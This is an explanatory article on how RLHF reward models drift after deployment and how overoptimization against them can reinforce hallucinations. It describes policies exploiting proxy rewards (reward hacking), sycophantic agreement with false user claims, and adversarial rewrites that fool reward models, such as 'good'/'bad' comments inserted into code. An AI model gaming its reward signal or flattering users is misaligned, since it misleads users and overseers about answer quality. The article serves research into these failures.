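# Reward model drift after deployment, and how it can reinforce hallucinations

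## What is a reward model, and in what sense can it drift?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how highly people would rate the answer. Developers of large language models build reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer, and because training uses far more judgements than people could give. They collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to it, and then use the model's scores in place of further human judgements. Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the modern form of RLHF to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues on agents that play Atari games. OpenAI used RLHF to train the first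 ChatGPT in 2022.

A reward model usually stays as it is once its own training ends. Its surroundings do not: new users arrive, facts change, and developers retrain the language model whose answers it scores. Reward model drift is the resulting loss of quality, a fall in the model's accuracy or calibration because what it scores, or what counts as a good answer, has changed. (Calibration is the agreement between a stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right.)

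### One question through the pipeline

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions, which reinforcement learning calls the policy. Suppose that in 2021 a developer gives it the prompt "Which country has the most people?" and samples two answers. Answer A is "China, with India close behind." Answer B is "India, which has overtaken China." An annotator correctly prefers A, because India did not pass China until 2023. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one item of preference data.

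To turn many such items into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5 (these numbers, like the annotators, are invented). The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is about 82%. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction.

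Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices probable. The loss for one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Because the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and the correction to the parameters would have been much larger. Over many annotators, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities match the proportion of annotators who prefer each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly describes reward learning as fitting a score whose pairwise probabilities approximate those of a population of annotators. The loss does not measure whether an answer is true. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

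The last step is to train the policy. It generates fresh answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI model of 2022 that set the pattern, Lambert counts about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. The objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

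E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the policy before this stage of training. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the reference model's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes it as a guard against extreme overoptimization, which means continuing to train after a rising score has stopped bringing better answers.

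The population question shows what β does. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each half the time. The objective is then highest when the policy gives A with probability σ(1.5/β). When β is 1, that probability is 82%, the same as the annotators' split. It falls to 62% when β is 3 and rises to 95% when β is 0.5, so a weak penalty makes the policy more one-sided than the annotators.

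### How a fixed model can drift

A reward model's accuracy depends on both its parameters and the data it is applied to. For example, a reward model might pick the answer people prefer in 90% of comparisons on short factual questions but only 60% on legal ones. If legal questions make up a tenth of the traffic, its overall accuracy is 87%. If they grow to half, its accuracy falls to 75%, even though its parameters haven't changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the distribution that the optimised policy produces. Drift after deployment also has sources other than the policy.

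New kinds of prompt are the simplest of them. A reward model fitted to short trivia questions may have to score the population question inside a request for a two-page school worksheet, or in Bengali. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied 192 real cases in which prompts differed over time, between groups of users or between regions. It trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts and found that they followed instructions less well as the prompts shifted. These were language models, so the study does not measure the effect on reward models. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports that a reward model trained on mathematics problems carried over to physics and chemistry but did markedly worse on psychology and history.

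The answers also change whenever a developer retrains or replaces the policy. The new version might answer the population question with three paragraphs, a table and figures to the nearest thousand, a format that annotators never compared with any other. Ackermann and colleagues trace the problem to the reward model having learned only from the starting policy's replies, while every update takes the policy further from them. Switching to another model family can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps than Qwen models, so the other family's style is unfamiliar to a scorer trained on only one.

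A reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes, but it does not always do so. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced during a training run against an answer key. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the policy did not learn to inflate it. A hundred steps on questions with known answers is a mild test compared with months of open-ended use, but it shows that a reward can stay calibrated on new answers.

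Changed facts work differently, because the prompt and the answers can stay exactly the same. In 2023 India's population passed China's. The reward model from the example still scores A ("China") at 2.0 and B ("India") at 0.5, which gives an 82% chance that a judge prefers "China", but a well-informed judge would now choose "India". The example is illustrative, but *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) gives the mathematics for a closely related problem, in which preferences change while the data accumulate. It replaces the score r(x, y) with r(x, y, t), which also depends on time. It assumes only that the total change has an upper limit, which allows for sudden jumps, and facts usually change suddenly. An ordinary reward model has no t, so an answer that was right in 2021 and wrong in 2024 gets the same score in both years.

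Finally, the people giving feedback may change. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), reports that roughly half of OpenAI's early evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, about half were between 25 and 34, and the company had selected evaluators for agreement with its researchers' judgements. A reward model fitted to such a pool predicts that pool's preferences. Paid annotators may like an answer that adds India's position, while people asking on a phone may want only the name of the country. If the second group supplies the next labels, the old probabilities will be inaccurate even though nobody has made a mistake. They can also be inaccurate from the start for a minority within the pool. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that high accuracy on held-out data can coexist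 with systematic failure for some raters.

Real shifts usually involve several changes at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that reward models lost accuracy when tested across public preference datasets, but the datasets differed in several ways. HelpSteer3 has much longer prompts than Anthropic's helpfulness data and uses graded preferences from several annotators, while UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. The paper therefore does not attribute the loss to any single factor, and anyone who sees a deployed reward model lose accuracy will have the same difficulty identifying the cause.

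### Where the scores go after release

One use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the system shows the user the one with the highest score. This involves no training of the policy, so an error in the scores affects users immediately. Suppose the policy has been updated and answers "China" only one time in ten. If the system samples ten answers and selects with the 2021 reward model, it will show "China" whenever that answer appears among the ten. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9^10, so the stale reward model raises the error rate from 10% to about 65%.

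Developers also use reward models to filter data. In rejection sampling, Lambert explains, the policy generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best. Choosing the best answer to each prompt relies only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which the reward model was trained to make. Choosing the highest scores across all prompts also requires scores for different prompts to be comparable. In Lambert's worked example with five prompts, the top five scores include two answers to one prompt and none to another. The Bradley–Terry loss never compares answers to different prompts, so it does not put their scores on a common scale. Liu and colleagues advise treating such scores mainly as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

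That advice matters for monitoring too. An operator can use the reward model to score a sample of live answers each day and plot the average, which costs little and needs no annotators. But every fault in the reward model affects the plot. If the policy switched from "China" to "India" after an update, the 2021 reward model would score the correction as a decline in quality.

Developers also use the scores when they repeat the RLHF steps for the next round of training. Between rounds, a reward model can rank new answers, select examples for annotation and supply the reward for another policy update. New labels may come from paid annotators or from users, for instance through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in products such as ChatGPT. Lambert says that whether a company trains on users' ratings or only evaluates with them varies by application. Liu and colleagues include re-annotation,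 retraining and recalibration in the running costs of a deployed reward model, because the answers it scores change as the policy improves.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or unsupported by its source. The definition applies regardless of how the model came to produce the statement. If a model says today that China is the most populous country, that counts as a hallucination, even though it was true when the model learned it. An invented census figure also counts, as does a claim in a summary that is missing from the original document.

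Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them even when that makes the answer less accurate. Casper and colleagues list it separately from hallucination among the failings of deployed models. They say that RLHF can amplify sycophancy in some cases, but it was unclear when they wrote how much RLHF causes it.

Sycophancy and hallucination overlap when a user writes "China is still the most populous country, isn't it?" and the model replies "Yes, that's right," because the reply is false and follows the user's lead. If the user instead asks neutrally which country is most populous, and the model makes up a date for the last Indian census in its answer, it is hallucinating without being sycophantic. Sycophancy can also occur without a checkable falsehood, as when a model calls a weak business plan promising because its author is clearly proud of it.

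### Drift and feedback bias

Feedback bias is a systematic error in the human judgements. In classifying the problems of RLHF, Casper and colleagues separate faults in the human feedback from faults in the reward model. They cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. A reward model that learned those evaluators' judgements perfectly would miss the same errors.

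The population question shows the difference between the two faults. Suppose a team collects 1,000 new judgements on answers A and B, and 900 favour "India". The 2021 reward model predicted that 82% would favour "China", but only 10% did, so the model has drifted. Retraining on the new labels should correct it. Now suppose instead that the annotators have not followed the news, and 800 of the 1,000 favour "China". The old model's prediction of 82% still closely matches the feedback, so the model has not drifted, and retraining would barely change it. The feedback itself is factually wrong, and the reward model reproduces the error.

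A change of fact can cause either drift or feedback bias, depending on whether the annotators have noticed it. Fresh labels are enough to find drift, but finding feedback bias requires comparing the labels with a source of truth that does not depend on the annotators, such as an answer key, a document or an expert with time to check.

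## How does a reward model lose accuracy away from its training data?

The easiest way to measure the loss is to keep the reward model fixed, change only the text it scores, and count how often it still gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues did this in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), using an open reward model from OpenAssistant, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa. Their test data were pairs of summaries, each labelled with the one a person had preferred. They machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

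| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model initially scored about 22 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Translating the prompts lowered its accuracy by 2 points, and translating the answers, which were summaries, lowered it by almost 7, to 65.7%. The survey by Liu and colleagues incorrectly attributes the 65.7% to random word changes.

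The last column shows the calibration error, which measures how far the reward model's confidence is from its accuracy. Its confidence in a comparison is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scoring answer. LeVine and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bands of confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more comparisons. Translating the answers clearly increased the error, while translating only the prompts slightly reduced it.

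Translation produces only one size of shift, so the same researchers also damaged the English text to varying degrees by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. More damage to the summaries lowered both accuracy and confidence. With light damage, accuracy fell faster, which left the reward model overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell close to accuracy, and calibration was better than on clean text. In an invented example, confidence and accuracy might be 85% and 75% on clean text, 80% and 62% after light damage, and 53% and 52% once the summaries are nonsense.

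The way confidence is calculated may explain why moderate shifts are the worst. Confidence depends only on the gap between the two summaries' scores, not on how familiar the text is. A lightly damaged summary keeps most of the features that the reward model learned to score, such as length and vocabulary, so the gap can stay wide even when those features no longer indicate which summary people would prefer. When both summaries are nonsense, they have lost those features and their scores converge. Summaries translated into French behaved much like text with about 15% of its words damaged. LeVine and colleagues suspect that multilingual pre-training gives French and English text similar internal representations, so the reward model scores French as if it were nearly familiar.

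Good calibration on nonsense text is of little use, because a reward model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. Overconfidence on text that still looks ordinary matters more, since new users and new versions of a policy mostly produce text of that kind.

Even when the prompts consisted entirely of random words, the reward model's accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected, apparently because it was judging the summaries largely without reference to the source text. A reward model that uses the source so little is poorly equipped to detect hallucinations, meaning claims that the source does not contain.

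These results come from one small model and one dataset. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that random word damage does not represent any real shift, and that the human label may no longer hold when the damage is heavy. Machine translation can also spoil a good summary, which would make the reward model look worse than it is.

### Stronger reward models under small changes

Newer reward models are more accurate to begin with, but they can also lose much of that accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten of the leading models on RewardBench, a standard public test on which the best models exceed 95% accuracy. They rewrote the test items in 28 ways that should not change which of the two answers ranks higher. Some rewrites imitated ordinary noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases. Others were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line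 of the correct program and "good" after every line of the wrong one. Accuracy fell for both small and large models, and dropped below 50% under some of the adversarial changes.

The mathematics items gave the clearest result. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every incorrect solution has it under a heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Part of the original score must therefore have come from recognising the format, which was correlated with correctness in that test but need not be elsewhere.

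The hostile changes are more extreme than what a deployed model would meet. Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15 points on chat and 21 on reasoning across all the rewrites. Paraphrasing alone, which is closer to what a new group of users would do, lowered accuracy by about 5 points on both chat and reasoning, but by nearly 12 on safety questions.

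A high rank on a public benchmark is also a poor guide to how well a reward model will perform on other data. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) tested current reward models on prompts selected adaptively from an open pool, with answers from a varied set of language models. The resulting ranking differed significantly from those on earlier benchmarks. An operator who chose a reward model from a leaderboard may therefore have picked one that performs comparatively badly on the operator's own traffic.

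### How training moves the answers

None of these tests involved a policy that was learning from the scores. Training a policy also shifts the answers that the reward model has to judge, even if the users and their questions stay the same. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this shift by fitting a reward model to 50,000 comparisons, freezing it, and training a policy on its judgements. During training, they repeatedly drew new pairs of answers from the current policy and checked how often the frozen model ranked them correctly.

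They could check this exactly because they had invented tasks with a known scoring rule. In one, the policy had to write 50 words and scored a point for each of 30 target words it included. In another, it had to work through an arithmetic expression step by step. The rule supplied all the labels, so any loss of accuracy came from the reward model and not from wrong feedback. Accuracy generally fell as training proceeded, most of all on these two tasks. At some points it was about 50%, which is no better than choosing between two new answers at random.

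The word task shows how this could happen. An untrained policy will rarely write a passage with fifteen of the target words, so the original comparisons contain little that would help a reward model tell fifteen from sixteen. The reward model has to make that distinction once the policy has improved.

When Singhal and colleagues gave the reward model new labels during training, its accuracy stayed above chance on the policy's changing answers. The new pairs could evidently still be ranked, and the frozen model had become outdated. Some of its fall in accuracy might still have come from the pairs becoming harder to rank, since a policy's answers to the same prompt may grow more alike as it improves, and similar answers are harder for any scorer to rank.

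The policies on the invented tasks had between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and collecting target words is not much like answering questions. On a more realistic chat task, the updated reward model had a smaller advantage over the frozen one. The experiment shows that training alone can make a useful reward model worthless, but this could happen much faster or slower in a large commercial system.

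### Proxy and gold curves

A reward model whose accuracy on the newest answers has fallen to just above chance may still push the policy in the right direction on average, so low accuracy does not by itself mean that the policy is getting worse. To find when the answers start to get worse, a researcher has to track both the proxy reward, which training is raising, and the gold reward, a more trusted measure of quality.

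Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping a tenth for testing. They then optimised a policy against each small model and recorded the scores from both the small model (proxy) and the large one (gold). As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

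They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficient α sets how quickly R rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. Logarithms here and below are natural.

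The curve for best-of-n is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the selected answers are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a definite number of samples. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 148 samples. Sampling 22,000 answers would bring d to 3 and cut the gain from 1 to 0.75, even though the winning answer would have a higher proxy score.

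Under reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the decline beyond it is more gradual than under best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a comparable result, so a KL value that was safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

These formulas describe the measurements and do not follow from a theory. Gao and colleagues admit that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But they proposed the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

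In the same experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality held up for longer. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Policies trained with and without the KL penalty from the RLHF objective had about the same gold reward at any given KL divergence. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, which can still be useful when nobody knows where gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

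Later work has found the same general pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy straight from comparisons and have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Liu and colleagues report that the scorer implicit in a policy trained this way can do worse than an explicit reward model on another policy's answers, with accuracy falling by up to 7%.

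The gold curves cannot reveal feedback bias, because the gold reward is itself a model's score. If the large reward model scored confident falsehoods above honest uncertainty, the gold curve would show an improvement when a policy learned to produce them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Why more data from the original policy may not be enough

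More comparisons improved the gold reward, but Ackermann and colleagues argue that no number of them would remove the peak if both answers in every comparison come from the starting policy, π₁. Their argument also assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with some fixed true reward, and that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces that reward exactly.

Let L₁(θ) be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of answers from the starting policy, π₁. Training on a limited dataset finds parameters that come close to minimising L₁, while training on unlimited data finds the parameters that minimise it exactly, which Ackermann and colleagues call θ°.

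After some training the policy has become πᵢ, and the reward model has to score a different mixture of answers. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the expected loss on pairs from πᵢ, and θ* the parameters that minimise it. Because θ* is by definition the best choice for these pairs,

Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*).

This inequality does not depend on the number of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons from π₁ brings the fitted parameters closer to θ°, but θ* is the right choice for scoring the current policy's answers. Training on scores from θ° steers the policy towards answers that score well under θ°. The policy that scores highest under θ° can score no higher under θ* than the policy trained directly on θ*.

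The two sets of parameters differ because of the assumption that no setting reproduces the true reward exactly. If one did, it would minimise the loss on every mixture of answers, and unlimited data from π₁ would be enough to find it, since a language model gives every possible answer at least a small probability. Without such a setting, the reward model must be wrong on some answers. Minimising L₁ puts the errors where they add least to it, which is on the kinds of answer that π₁ seldom writes but πᵢ may write all the time.

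For example, suppose that people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, so that answers of 150 and 250 words are equally good. A deliberately crude reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, where longer is always better, so the reward model learns to add a fixed amount for each word and ranks every pair correctly.

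Training on this score makes the answers longer. Once their lengths are spread evenly between 150 and 250 words, the longer answer is better in only half of the pairs, so the reward model's accuracy is 50%. Once the lengths are between 250 and 350 words, it gets every pair wrong. More comparisons of short answers would only make the estimate of the amount to add per word more precise, while comparisons of long answers would have shown that the amount should be negative for answers of that length.

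Limited data can cause much the same failure even in a reward model that can represent the true reward. Suppose the model can fit a curve. Unlimited comparisons of the short answers would be enough to locate the peak at 200 words, because people's choices would become less one-sided as the lengths approached it. But the estimate could be badly off if the model had only a few hundred comparisons.

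Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy problem whose true reward has many peaks and troughs. Their reward model is a network with only four hidden units, far too small to reproduce that reward function. It ranked the initial policy's samples accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

The inequality shows that θ° is no better than θ* on the new answers, but it does not give the size of any difference. The toy problem cannot settle this for a reward model with billions of parameters, where the difference might be large or negligible. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model generally cannot represent human preferences exactly. This is plausible, but a model that is only slightly wrong about those preferences would also meet that condition.

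Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, approach the value of extra data from the other side. Their theory puts no limit on what the reward model can represent. It treats the true rewards of the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and asks how much any policy could gain from M comparisons with a KL divergence of at most K. The gain cannot exceed

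σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms inside the brackets reflect limits on how far the policy can move and how much information the comparisons contain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only about 2pM of these will suit the prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If K is smaller than the logarithm, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If K is larger, the comparisons cannot guide the extra movement, and the policy risks following errors in the proxy. The sensible KL limit therefore grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

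To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that each proxy could reach kept rising. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so we can't tell from this proxy which formula is right, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. Over this 500-fold increase in comparisons, √(log M) grows by only about 40%.

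These results are compatible with Ackermann and colleagues' argument. More data from the original policy removes errors caused by having too little data, but it may leave other errors in place. The 2026 experiments scored only answers from the original policy, and the optimisation consisted of selecting or reweighting those answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual policy training, and with human preferences, to future work.

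### How selection finds a rare error

A reward model can fail badly even when no new kind of answer appears. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are false in a particular way, and the reward model always ranks these above the others but gets every other comparison right. Under best-of-n sampling, the user gets a false answer whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

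Suppose also that the true quality of the ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each false answer has a true quality of −2.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Chance of a false answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 0.3 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 92% | −1.6 |

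The last column has the same shape as a gold curve. At first, quality improves because the system has more ordinary answers to choose from and false ones seldom appear. The selected answer's score rises throughout, but its quality peaks at around a dozen samples. After that, each additional sample barely improves the best ordinary answer but gives a false one another chance to appear.

An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal this problem. Only about 2% of random pairs of answers from this policy would contain one false answer and one ordinary answer. The reward model would get those pairs wrong and the rest right, so its accuracy would be about 98%. Yet when the same model is used to choose among 256 answers, it returns a false one more than nine times in ten. Average accuracy weights each error by how often it occurs in the test pairs, whereas selection depends on the highest-scoring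 answers.

No real reward model is that consistent, and a fault that only sometimes ranked the false answer first would need more samples to do the same damage. The effect of taking more samples also depends on which answers the reward model overrates. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calculates an example with five possible answers and an average true reward of 0.31 before any selection. When the reward model overrates two rare bad answers, best-of-n first raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. When it overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, the true reward falls from the start because the policy already gives that answer often.

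### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward model's scores never affect which answer ranks highest. If every score is off by the same constant, the constant cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula and doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects. The best policy in reinforcement learning also stays the same, because the constant shifts every policy's average reward equally. These results hold even if the constant varies between prompts.

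Doubling every score doesn't affect best-of-n, because the order of the answers stays the same, but under the RLHF objective it has the same effect as halving β. Ranking the bad answers in the wrong order doesn't affect best-of-n either, as long as none of them is ranked first.

The distance a policy has moved therefore does not determine how much harm the reward model's errors do. Wahi gives a counterexample in which three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, but the reward model overrates one of them by a full point. A policy that gives one of the correctly scored answers 70% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.28 from the starting policy, yet its average score is less inflated than before. A policy that raises the overrated answer from 33% to 40% has a KL divergence of only 0.013, but its average score is more inflated.

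A limit on KL divergence can limit how much the reward model's average error changes as the policy moves. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the average can change by at most M√(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.08, that is a fifth of M. At a KL divergence of 2, which best-of-n reaches with about 19 samples, the bound equals M. The average error could never change by more than M anyway, so the bound is uninformative from that point on. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves run to a KL divergence of 10, so this is true for most of their range.

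Random noise in the scores is a less obvious case. Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with the quality of the answer, and that both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that an answer whose score is s points above the average is then, on average, better than the average answer by

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Half of any gain in score is real if the noise has the same variance as the true reward, and a tenth is real if the noise has nine times the variance. The real gain is never negative under these conditions, so choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality on average, and gold reward need not fall however hard the system optimises.

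Quality did fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so this simple noise can't be the only cause. They expect that most of the decline came from answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where features that used to indicate quality no longer did. They associate the noise with a lower α, which slows the improvement, and these failures with β, which eventually reverses it. The 1% of false answers in the table break the condition more directly. Their scores are too high because of the kind of answer they are, so the error is tied to poor quality, and selecting for high scores selects for both.

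## Why do reward models give high scores to false answers?

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer with one that returns a score. The reward model's knowledge therefore comes mostly from pretraining, and policies often make claims that this knowledge doesn't cover. If a policy writes that a minor composer was born in Graz in 1871, the reward model may have no information to check the claim against, but it still returns a score.

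### Missing knowledge

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what fine-tuned models do in this position. They call an input unfamiliar if it requires knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches the model one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar inputs, namely the prediction with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples:

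P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ).

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the label of example i, and L is the training loss. The guess P is the same for every input.

For a reward model that predicts whether an answer is true, the blind guess is the proportion of unfamiliar training examples labeled "true". Suppose this is 70%. With the usual logarithmic loss, predicting 0.7 every time gives an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for predicting 0.5 and 0.76 for predicting 0.9. A reward model that can't distinguish the true examples from the false ones therefore minimizes its loss by predicting 0.7 for all of them. It will later give a score of about 0.7 to an invented birth date for the composer.

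To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B into reward models that judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and short trivia questions (TriviaQA). They measured a question's unfamiliarity by how little probability the original model gave the correct option on MMLU, and by how many of its 12 sampled answers were wrong on TriviaQA. In the training data, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct for one reward model and all false for another. As the test questions became less familiar, the first reward model's scores moved towards 1 for every answer, including false ones, while the second's moved towards 0, even for true ones.

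A related experiment on policies shows that a label's effect depends on which examples have it, as well as how many. When the target answer for unfamiliar training questions was "I don't know", the policy gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" targets were assigned to random training questions, familiarity didn't affect how often the policy gave that answer.

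### When a guess earns more than "I don't know"

Missing knowledge does less damage if the policy has a reason to keep quiet. Kang and colleagues trained policies on the same two question sets with fixed rewards of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. If the policy has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3.

A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3, so a guess with probability p of being correct earned 5p − 3 on average. In one version, abstaining also earned −3, so guessing scored better on average whenever p was above zero. A random choice among four options, for example, has p = 0.25 and earns −1.75 on average. In the other version, abstaining earned 0, so guessing scored better only when p was above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, policies trained on the first version increasingly guessed at random, while those trained on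 the second increasingly abstained.

Suppose a correct answer scores a, a wrong one −b and abstention c. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being correct is above (b + c)/(a + b). A reward model fitted to preferences has no explicit value for c. The score it happens to give "I don't know" takes that role, and if that score is no higher than its score for a wrong answer, the policy maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

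### Conservative reward models

A reward model's blind guess about unfamiliar claims depends on which model wrote the unfamiliar answers in its training data. GPT-3.5 can write accurately about more obscure people than Llama 2 7B can, so its biographies contain true facts that a reward model built on Llama cannot check. These facts are labeled "true", which raises the blind guess. If Llama writes the training answers, subjects that are unfamiliar to the reward model are also unfamiliar to Llama, which tends to make up claims about them. Most of the unfamiliar claims are then labeled "false", so the blind guess is low. Kang and colleagues call a reward model that gives unfamiliar claims low scores "conservative".

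Kang and colleagues compared the two sources of training data on short biographies and on the premises of books and films. The automated tool FActScore split each answer into single facts, checked them using retrieved documents, and gave +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. The standard reward model was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 and the conservative one on answers from Llama, with 10,000 labelled answers per task for each model. The standard model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. They then trained a policy on each reward model.

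| Training of the policy | True facts, biographies | True facts, plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two policies trained by reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, but the one with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. It also produced at least as many true facts as the policy with supervised fine-tuning only, so its higher percentage of true facts was not simply a result of saying less. For plots, 54% true facts corresponds to about 85 false facts for every 100 true ones, and 80% corresponds to 25.

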